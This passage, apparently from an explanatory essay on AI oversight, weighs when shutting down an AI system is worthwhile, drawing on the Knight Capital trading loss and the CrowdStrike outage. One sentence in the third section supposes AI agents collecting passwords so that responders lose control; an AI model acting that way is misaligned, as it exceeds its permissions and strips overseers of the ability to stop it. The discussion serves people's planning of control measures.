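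The harm a shutdown averts depends on whether it works and how soon it comes. If it had only a 60% chance of working, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 4.2%. Delay also raises the threshold, because less harm is left to prevent.

### The cost of delay, and of a mistake

Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that a technician had failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. A setting that activated the new software on the other seven revived an obsolete program on that server. When the market opened, the program did not track which customer orders it had already filled, so it kept sending more. Knight made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

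The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight had no agreed procedure for disconnecting its system from the market while looking for the cause, so staff tried to repair it as it traded. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started the obsolete program on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alarms. Disconnecting first would have cost far less, even if the firm had lost a whole morning's business.

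Waiting to check is sometimes justified, though. Suppose an AI system might be causing harm at the same $10 million a minute, a shutdown would cost $50 million, and a ten-minute check would settle whether the alarm was real. If the alarm has a 5% chance of being real, waiting risks an expected $5 million of harm and saves an expected $47.5 million by avoiding a needless shutdown, so the check is worthwhile. If the chance is 80%, waiting risks $80 million to save $10 million. Knight's staff could see millions of unexplained trades, so they were clearly in the second case. The calculation assumes that responders will still have control after ten minutes, which isn't safe to assume with agents that are collecting passwords.

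CrowdStrike demonstrated the opposite danger on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update at 04:09 UTC to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a crashed computer often couldn't receive the correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

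Withdrawing an AI model would not normally crash its customers' computers, and the developer could restore access at any time. But the case shows how expensive a mistake can be when one organisation can reach millions of machines at once. If a false shutdown cost $5.4 billion instead of $50 million, shutting down a model to prevent $2 billion of harm would never be worthwhile, even if the alarm were certain to be real. The more that airlines and hospitals rely on a single model without a fallback, the closer the cost of shutting it down would come to $5.4 billion, and the harder it would be to justify using the switch.
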